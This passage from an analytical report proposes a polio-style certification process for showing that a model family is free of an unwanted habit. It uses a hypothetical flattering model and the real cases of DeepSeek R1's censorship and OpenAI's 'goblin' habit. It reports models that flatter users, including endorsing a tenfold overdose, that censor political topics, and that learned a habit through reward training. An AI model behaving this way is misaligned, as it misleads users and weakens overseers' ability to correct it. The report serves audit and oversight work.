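| 3 | 2.5% | $75,000 | $150,000 | $225,000 |
| 4 | 1.25% | $37,500 | $200,000 | $237,500 |

The managers should plan three surveys and declare success if all three are clean. There would still be a 3 percent chance (0.025/0.825) that pigs remained. If a wrong declaration cost $30 million, six surveys would be best.

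The review cites a study of foxes on Phillip Island, near Melbourne, to support its point that managers should consider a program's cost as well as its probability of success. The foxes preyed on a colony of little penguins. A bridge connects the island to the mainland, so a new fox could arrive the day after managers correctly declared the island free of foxes. Spending money on watching the bridge might then do more good than searching the island again.

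This rule is harder to apply to Alder. Two surviving pigs can repopulate an island, but a flattering model that nobody uses or builds on does almost no harm. The harm from missing a model depends on how many users and descendants it has, so the auditor should search longest among the models with the most of either. It also depends on the type of flattery, so the auditor should run many more tests for endorsing a tenfold overdose than for praising a weak poem.

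The developer also should not be the one to estimate how much harm a mistake would do. It pays for the tests, while the harm from missing a model that still has the behavior falls mostly on users. A developer that counted only its own costs would stop testing too early, perhaps without any dishonesty. Someone who represents the users should set the estimate of harm before testing begins.

### What replaces the waiting period

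To persist, an infection has to keep reaching new hosts, and each new host is another chance for a doctor to notice it. Suppose polio were spreading at 200 infections a month, one infection in 200 caused paralysis, and doctors reported every case. The chance of a month without paralysis would be 0.995^200, or 37 percent. The chance of a year without paralysis would be about 6 in a million, because 2,400 people would have been infected.

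The old Alder can survive without being run, so a year in which its weights sit on a drive adds no evidence that the behavior is gone. People who use a flattering model may not complain either, since most people don't mind hearing that their business plan is excellent. A certifier should therefore count completed work instead of months.

The decision depends first on the number of tests. If 20 or more models in a family of 2,000 have the behavior, it takes 410 random tests to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one case, assuming the cautious sensitivity of 68 percent from the blind controls. Repeats of the same test on the same files don't count.

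The certifier should also count false alarms, which are the nearest equivalent to non-polio paralysis. At the rate seen in the blind trial, 410 tests should produce about 20 false alarms even if the whole family is clean. The chance of getting fewer than ten with the same test, honestly reported, is less than 1 percent. If an auditor reports so few, the graders may have become lenient, or someone may have left out awkward results. The expected rate comes from only 60 clean controls, though, so the auditor should run more of them before setting a minimum number of false alarms.

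New models need a separate count because they can bring the behavior back. If 300 new models in a row pass, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that less than about 1.5 percent of new models have it. A family that gains 50 models every three months would take a year and a half to produce 300. One that grew as fast as Qwen's would take less than two days, but those uploads might be mostly compressed copies of a few popular models. The 300 should therefore include a minimum number of each kind of derived model. If the family has stopped growing, the auditor only has to check that no new models have appeared.

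The certifier should set a minimum for every branch and context as well as a total, because averages can hide gaps, as Nigeria showed. Polio officials now examine districts this way. In 2025, only 16 of the 24 countries they watched most closely met the paralysis target in more than 80 percent of districts, according to GPEI. For Alder, the auditor could estimate what share of real conversations falls within the tested contexts. If 30 percent are in untested languages, coverage can't exceed 70 percent, however many English prompts the auditor sends.

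Another measure that would transfer well comes from polio laboratories, which compare the genes of each new virus with those of earlier ones. They call a virus an orphan if it differs too much from all of them, because it must have been spreading undetected. African countries found 204 orphans between 2022 and November 2025, mostly in Nigeria and Chad. A model that clearly descends from Alder, but whose parent is missing from the auditor's list, is also an orphan. If auditors keep finding orphans, the list is too incomplete for a certificate, even if every orphan passes its tests.

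### Who could sign

Polio programs separate the people who do the work from the people who certify it. The national program appoints the national committee, which is one reason to let that committee report but not certify. According to GPEI's *Global Commission for the Certification of Poliomyelitis Eradication (GCC) reviews criteria* (2018), the GCC is independent of WHO and of the national vaccination and surveillance programs. It has also been willing to criticize the people it judges, as in November 2024, when it complained that they had changed the certification timetable without consulting it and warned that repeated extensions could damage the program's reputation.

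AI has nothing like this commission, but some independent evaluators now work inside AI companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

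| Possible signer | Access | Independence | Reach over other people's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Its own weights, logs and training data | Weak, since it benefits from a clean result | Can test public models, and can write duties into future licenses |
| Outside evaluators with inside access | Whatever the developer has agreed to | Better, but the developer controls the access | Can test public models; inside access ends at the developer's own systems |
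| A public body | Depends on its legal powers and technical staff | Independent of the developer, but open to political pressure | Could demand records and tests from companies in its own country |

Evaluators with inside access are best placed to check what outsiders can't see, such as whether the company deleted its old checkpoints or reused the reward model. But OpenAI and Anthropic can't give them access to another company's private model. A public body could demand that access if the law allowed it, but only in its own jurisdiction.

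The job could be divided as in the polio arrangement. The developer would supply its records, and the embedded evaluators would check them and write the dossier. A separate commission, whose members had no stake in the result, would sign the dossier or refuse. The commission should include people from outside the developer's country, and ideally a public body would give it the power to demand evidence. It would also need the cooperation of libraries such as Hugging Face, which hold many of the family's files and can see new uploads.

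The commission must be free to refuse indefinitely. If the developer can replace its members after a refusal, their signatures aren't worth much.

### A certificate for Alder

A certificate also needs an end date. If each new model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of bringing the habit back, as assumed earlier, adding 50 untested models would lower the probability of freedom from about 95 to 90 percent. That would be a reasonable point for the certificate to expire. A family growing at Qwen's rate would add 50 models in about six hours, so a fast-growing family can stay certified only if somebody tests new models as they appear.

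The polio program has not settled when a region should lose its certification. The GCC lists three possible grounds for vaccine-derived virus: evidence that the certifiers missed an outbreak, a return to the oral vaccine, or more than 12 months of renewed spread. An imported case is not enough. Africa kept its wild polio certification after virus from Pakistan caused an outbreak in the southeast of the continent, because the virus had not survived there unnoticed.

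Alder's commission could make the same distinction. If an affected model was already in the family on the survey date, the search missed it and the commission should revoke the certificate. If the model appeared later, the commission could suspend the certificate for that branch while the auditor tests the model's relatives. The certificate below uses illustrative numbers and assumes that somebody has already corrected or withdrawn the models known to flatter.

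| Part | Text of the certificate |
|---|---|
| Claim | The auditor found no confirmed case of the flattery habit, as defined in the attached definition, in a survey designed to detect it in 1 percent of the family |
| Scope | 2,000 listed models derived from the original Alder, including known distilled students, on the named public libraries and the company's own services, as they stood on the survey date |
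| Exclusions | Private models of other organizations; models missing from the list; untested languages; documented copies that somebody deliberately retrained to flatter; copies of the old weights that nobody can trace |
| Search | 410 random tests, 300 tests of new models, the minimum for each branch and context, and every false alarm, with the results of its follow-up |
| Confidence | If 20 or more listed models had the habit, the random survey had a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If only one had it, the chance was 14 percent. The probability that fewer than 20 have it is 95 percent for a reader who began at 50 percent, and 69 percent for one who began at 10 percent |
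| Safeguards | The company keeps its prompt against flattery, its complaint monitoring and its reward for reports until the first renewal |
| Expiry | After 12 months, or when 50 new models are waiting for a test, whichever comes first |
| Suspension | For any branch in which a new model has the habit, until the auditor has tested that model's parents and descendants |
| Withdrawal | A confirmed case that was in the family on the survey date; use of quarantined data or the old reward model in a new release; false or missing records; new controls showing that the test finds less than 68 percent of affected models |
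| Signatures | The commission, with any dissenting opinions attached. The developer and the evaluators sign only for the accuracy of the records they supplied |

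## Two real attempts: DeepSeek R1's censorship and OpenAI's goblins

Alder's certificate is hypothetical, but companies have tried to remove habits from real models, and there is enough public evidence to judge two of those attempts. Perplexity AI, a US search company, retrained the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 to stop it from censoring political topics. OpenAI tried to stop its own models from mentioning goblins so often.

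### What R1 censored

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model with 671 billion weights that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Users soon found that it avoided subjects that are politically sensitive in China. It did this even when people ran the downloaded model on their own computers, without the separate filter that chatbot websites often use, so the behavior was in the weights.

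In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) first had to separate R1's censorship from ordinary safety refusals. An existing set of 1,156 prompts about the Chinese Communist Party did little to separate the two, because one of OpenAI's models also refused about 83 percent of them, and many asked for something harmful. The researchers therefore counted only cases in which R1 avoided a question that other companies' models would answer.

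They gathered questions on 96 subjects from Reddit, Twitter and a language model, threw out any that one of three comparison models flagged as unsafe, and kept 10,030 English questions that R1 censored. R1 openly refused only 2.7 percent of these. For the rest, it skipped its reasoning and gave a stock answer favorable to China, so an auditor who counted only refusals would have missed nearly all the censorship.

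R1's censorship rate on this set is 100 percent because of how the researchers chose the questions. They also wrote 30 new questions on each of the 96 subjects, and R1 censored all 30 for 66 subjects. R1 censored 99.6 percent of the original questions when they were translated into Chinese, 81.3 percent in Korean and 61.2 percent in Farsi. The researchers saw no censorship when they asked R1 to summarize or translate articles on the same subjects.

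### The distilled models

DeepSeek also released six smaller models, which it made by training Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples from R1. Naseh and colleagues sent all 10,030 questions to each one. Each model censored between 0.15 and 0.30 percent of the questions, or about 15 to 30.

Most of those cases didn't fit the original definition, because the models wrote some reasoning before refusing. The researchers added a category for them. Without it, both Llama models would have scored zero.

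The researchers' next experiment suggests that these low rates have some explanation other than distillation removing most of the censorship. They took 1,000 examples for teaching a model to reason, added up to 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan, and trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on the mixture. They then asked it 200 other questions about Taiwan.

When 30 of the student's training examples (2.9 percent) were censored, it censored 191 of the 200 questions (95.5 percent). With ten censored examples, it censored 82 percent, or 98.5 percent if all ten used the same refusal sentence. The student also began to censor other sensitive subjects. Its scores on three reasoning benchmarks hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those would not have noticed the censorship.

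DeepSeek's own distilled models probably censored so little because few of their 800,000 training examples concerned sensitive subjects. Someone who trains a student model on R1's answers to questions about the news could get one that censors much more. An auditor of R1's family would need to know what data each student was trained on, and couldn't treat the six official models as typical.

### Three tests of the same model

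Even the low rate for the official models is in doubt. The largest of the six, a Llama model with 70 billion weights, did very differently in two other tests. Perplexity ran one, and *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) describes the other. It used a program that gets a model to list topics it would refuse, uses those topics to find more, and checks each with six ordinary requests.

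| Test | What it counted | Result for DeepSeek's 70-billion-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Naseh and colleagues | Refusals and stock answers to 10,030 English questions | 0.15 percent |
| Perplexity | Evasive or overly sanitized answers to more than 1,000 questions in several languages | 80.53, apparently a percentage |
| Rager and colleagues | Topics on which the model refused at least half of the requests | Refused topics such as Taiwan and human rights |

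Perplexity's figure comes from *R1 1776 Distill Llama 70B*, the company's Hugging Face page for its corrected version of this model. Perplexity's broader definition and its questions in other languages may explain part of the gap. They can't explain all of it, because Rager's team also found outright refusals. The testers may also have run the model with different settings. An auditor could check by running all three sets of questions on the same model file under the same settings, and should not treat any of the three figures as the model's true rate until then.

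### Perplexity's correction

To remove the censorship from R1, Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics and retrained the model on 40,000 prompts about them in several languages, calling the result R1 1776. According to Perplexity AI's *R1 1776*, the model's page on Hugging Face, human annotators and automated judges then checked its answers to more than 1,000 examples. For the 70-billion-weight version, Perplexity reported that the censorship score fell from 80.53 to 0.2, while the score on a math benchmark barely changed (94.5 before and 94.8 after).

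An independent test seemed to confirm the correction. Naseh and colleagues sent their 10,030 questions to the full-sized R1 1776 through Perplexity's API and found no censorship.

Rager and colleagues compared two copies of Perplexity's 70-billion-weight model, one at the original 16 bits per weight and one quantized to 8. The 8-bit copy refused to discuss ten groups of politically sensitive topics, while the 16-bit copy refused none of them. When asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, the 16-bit copy described the protests and the crackdown. The 8-bit copy skipped its reasoning and apologized that it could not answer.

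Rager's team reported which topics the model refused, not how often it refused each question, so their result can't be compared directly with Perplexity's 0.2. But they counted a topic only if the model refused at least half of the requests about it, so a few chance refusals probably don't explain the result.

The researchers saw similar censorship through Perplexity's own API. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the API was using a quantized version of the model, although the company had evaluated an unquantized one. Perplexity had fixed this by April 8, 2025.

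Commenters on a forum post about the finding, *The “uncensored” Perplexity-R1-1776 becomes censored again after quantizing*, suggested two explanations. One is that the retraining changed the weights so little that rounding undid the changes. The other is that DeepSeek trained R1 at 8-bit precision, so quantizing the corrected model partly restored the original. The second explanation fits the model in this experiment less well, because that model is based on Llama. Nobody in the discussion had measured the changes in the weights, the obvious way to test the first.

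### What zero out of 10,030 established

The clean result on R1 1776 is strong evidence, but only about English questions similar to those tested. The original R1 had censored every one of these prompts, so it served as a positive control, and the correction clearly had a large effect. By the rule of three, the censorship rate on similar questions should be below about 0.03 percent if the questions are independent. But they cover only 96 subjects, and if the answers within each subject always agreed, the limit would be about 3 percent.

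The questions would be a much weaker test of the 70-billion-weight version. DeepSeek's uncorrected model of that size censored only 0.15 percent of them in Naseh's test, so a corrected copy that censored none would score almost the same.

Naseh's result also doesn't conflict with Rager's if Naseh's team tested the service after Perplexity had fixed it. If they tested it earlier, the two groups may have tested different versions of the model or used questions that differed in some important way. An auditor can avoid this uncertainty by recording the date of every test and, where possible, the hash of the model file.

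The test left out other languages too. In *The model's output remains censored by CCP when using Chinese for dialogue*, a post on the Hugging Face page for R1 1776, the user iliang reported asking the model in Chinese whether Taiwan is a country. According to the post, the model answered that Taiwan has been an inseparable part of China since ancient times and that complete reunification is an inevitable trend. This closely resembles the stock answers that Naseh's team had collected from R1. Another user replied that nothing in the answer was obviously incorrect and quoted US diplomatic statements in its defense.

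This is one user's report of one answer, so it can't show how often this happens, but it does suggest testing R1 1776 in Chinese. Naseh's team had already translated their questions, and these would make a good test because R1 censored nearly all of them. The auditor would first have to decide whether a one-sided answer counts as censorship if the model gives its reasoning.

A censorship score also can't reveal new faults. In one answer that Naseh's team published, R1 1776 described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a manifesto for democracy. GPT-4.1, which the researchers used as a judge, identified both claims as false. One example doesn't show that the retraining caused such errors, but a model that answers every question can still misinform its users.

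### R1 1776's own family

In November 2025, Hugging Face listed 285 models as fine-tuned from R1, including R1 1776. Correcting R1 1776 did not change the other 284 or R1 itself.

By then R1 1776 had recorded descendants of its own: 11 fine-tuned models, 12 quantized copies, a merged model and an adapter. In March 2025 the page for the 70-billion-weight version listed 3 fine-tuned models and 18 quantized copies. Of these 46 direct descendants, 30 were quantized. An auditor should test those 30 first, because quantization brought the censorship back in Rager's experiment. Some may not censor, since quantization programs round weights in different ways and to different numbers of bits.

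It is unclear even which model the 70-billion-weight version was made from. Perplexity AI calls it a distilled version of R1 1776, while Rager and colleagues describe it as DeepSeek's distilled model after further fine-tuning. The difference matters because a model fine-tuned from DeepSeek's would start from weights trained on R1's original answers. Perplexity could settle the question by publishing its training records.

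R1 1776 should also pass a relearning test, but the test would be hard to run. Naseh's Qwen student learned to censor most questions about Taiwan from only ten examples, so any difference between R1 1776 and the control might show only within the first few examples. Only DeepSeek could supply the right control, a version of R1 from before it learned to censor. DeepSeek-V3, an earlier general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, wouldn't work because it censored 13.4 percent of the same questions.

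### How the goblins spread

OpenAI had much more control over its problem, because it owned the models, the training data and the logs. It first measured the habit in November 2025, when it checked GPT-5.1 after users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times and asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the model's launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent.

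This didn't look alarming at the time. OpenAI investigated again only after GPT-5.4 produced an even larger increase, and then found that the mentions were concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. That personality accounted for 2.5 percent of responses and 66.7 percent of goblin mentions. Per response, it produced about 78 times as many mentions as the rest of ChatGPT:

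(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

The Nerdy personality came from a system prompt asking for a playful mentor, and OpenAI had trained its models to follow that prompt well. The reward signal that favored goblins came from this training. Although OpenAI applied it only when the prompt was present, the prompt did not become a necessary trigger for goblins. As mentions increased with the prompt during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it.

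Reused outputs probably spread the habit further. Models trained with the reward wrote more answers with goblins, and some of the answers that models wrote during training became fine-tuning data. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". In the terms used for Alder, the habit had two sources, a reward model and a store of old outputs.

The search also showed that the original definition was too narrow, because raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were appearing too often too. Frogs were not part of the problem, since most mentions of them were justified. A count of creature words is easy to repeat, but it needs to exclude conversations where users ask about wildlife or fantasy games.

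### What OpenAI removed

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and goblin mentions from GPT-5.4 fell. Retiring it could by itself have prevented at most about two-thirds of the mentions, since the other third came from responses that didn't use the personality. OpenAI also removed the reward signal and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data.

Those were the right sources to deal with, but OpenAI acted too late for GPT-5.5, which was already in training. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. If OpenAI had traced the cause after its first measurement in November, it might have been able to clean the data before training began.

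In Codex, its programming tool, OpenAI added an instruction to GPT-5.5's prompt not to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant (quoted in Willison, 2026). This suppressed the habit in Codex but didn't remove it from the model, and OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the instruction. Auditors can use GPT-5.5 with the instruction switched off as a positive control, because a test that can't find goblins there isn't sensitive enough.

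One outsider ran a test of this sort without knowing the cause of the goblin mentions. *goblin mode 24 hours later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes about an hour of experiments with five GPT models. When asked what it would want to discuss about fantasy and adventure, GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins in none of ten answers, with or without the Codex instructions. The post treated these and similar results as evidence against a cause in training, but OpenAI's investigation then found that training was the cause.

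Ten answers were far too few, since a behavior that appears in 1 percent of answers would be absent from a sample of ten about 90 percent of the time. The answers may also have been collected in the wrong context. A commenter who had asked GPT-5.5 for a wry sense of humor and told it that goblins were welcome reported seeing them in every other reply of one conversation.

A better test would use positive controls that learned the habit in training, and *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) offers a starting point. The researchers gave a small Qwen model 10,000 ordinary prompts and a shortened version of the Nerdy instructions, plus an order to include a goblin in every answer. They kept only the answers that included one, to use as training data for other models. An auditor using this method should mix many ordinary answers into the training data, so that the controls aren't too easy to detect.

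### What later models show

Checking whether the removal worked requires testing models that OpenAI trained after cleaning the data. OpenAI apparently hasn't published a goblin rate for GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, or for any later model. Fewer goblin jokes online would be weak evidence that the removal worked, since people may have tired of the subject.

OpenAI already has a suitable way to measure the rate. For its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI took real conversations between users and GPT-5.5, had the largest GPT-5.6 model write a new final reply to each, and counted the replies that broke its content rules. The method can estimate even rare behavior. For example, OpenAI used it to predict that about 8.6 in every 100,000 replies would violate the harassment policy. When OpenAI checked the method by replaying GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5 itself, the estimates typically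 differed from the real rates by a factor of 1.2.

*Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* explains that the main problems left by this approach are getting enough conversations and having an audit sensitive enough to find the behavior in them. The second problem is unusually easy to solve for goblins, because a word search will find nearly every mention. People would still have to check a sample for relevance and look for creatures that aren't on the list.

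If GPT-5.5 mentioned a goblin earlier in a replayed conversation, the new model might continue the joke, and its rate of goblin mentions would look too high. OpenAI could leave those conversations out or report them separately. It should also replay some conversations with the old Nerdy prompt restored, because the habit was strongest with that prompt.

A low rate in GPT-5.6 would show that OpenAI's own line of models had improved. It would not cover student models that other developers trained on GPT-5.1's or GPT-5.5's answers, and nobody has a list of those. Such a list would be essential if a dangerous behavior had spread the same way, though it would hardly be worth the effort for a harmless verbal habit.

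The table compares both attempts with the main steps of the process described for Alder. For R1 1776, it also counts work by outside researchers.

| Step | R1 1776 | OpenAI's goblins |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Partial: clear categories in Naseh's test, but no agreement on whether one-sided answers count | Partial: easy to count, but the list of creatures grew and OpenAI published no acceptable rate |
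| Family list | Partial: Hugging Face records 46 direct descendants of the two versions, and the parentage of one version is unclear | Poor: covers OpenAI's main releases, but not other developers' students |
| Test sensitivity | Partial: R1 served as a positive control for the English questions, but not for Chinese or for the smaller version | Partial: a word search finds nearly every listed creature, but OpenAI reported no test with positive controls |
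| Containment | Poor: R1 and its other descendants remain available | Good but late: OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data after GPT-5.5 had started training |
| Follow-up | Partial: outsiders found the failure after quantization and Perplexity fixed its service, but other people's quantized copies remain | Partial: OpenAI reported the increase in GPT-5.5, but apparently no rate for later models |
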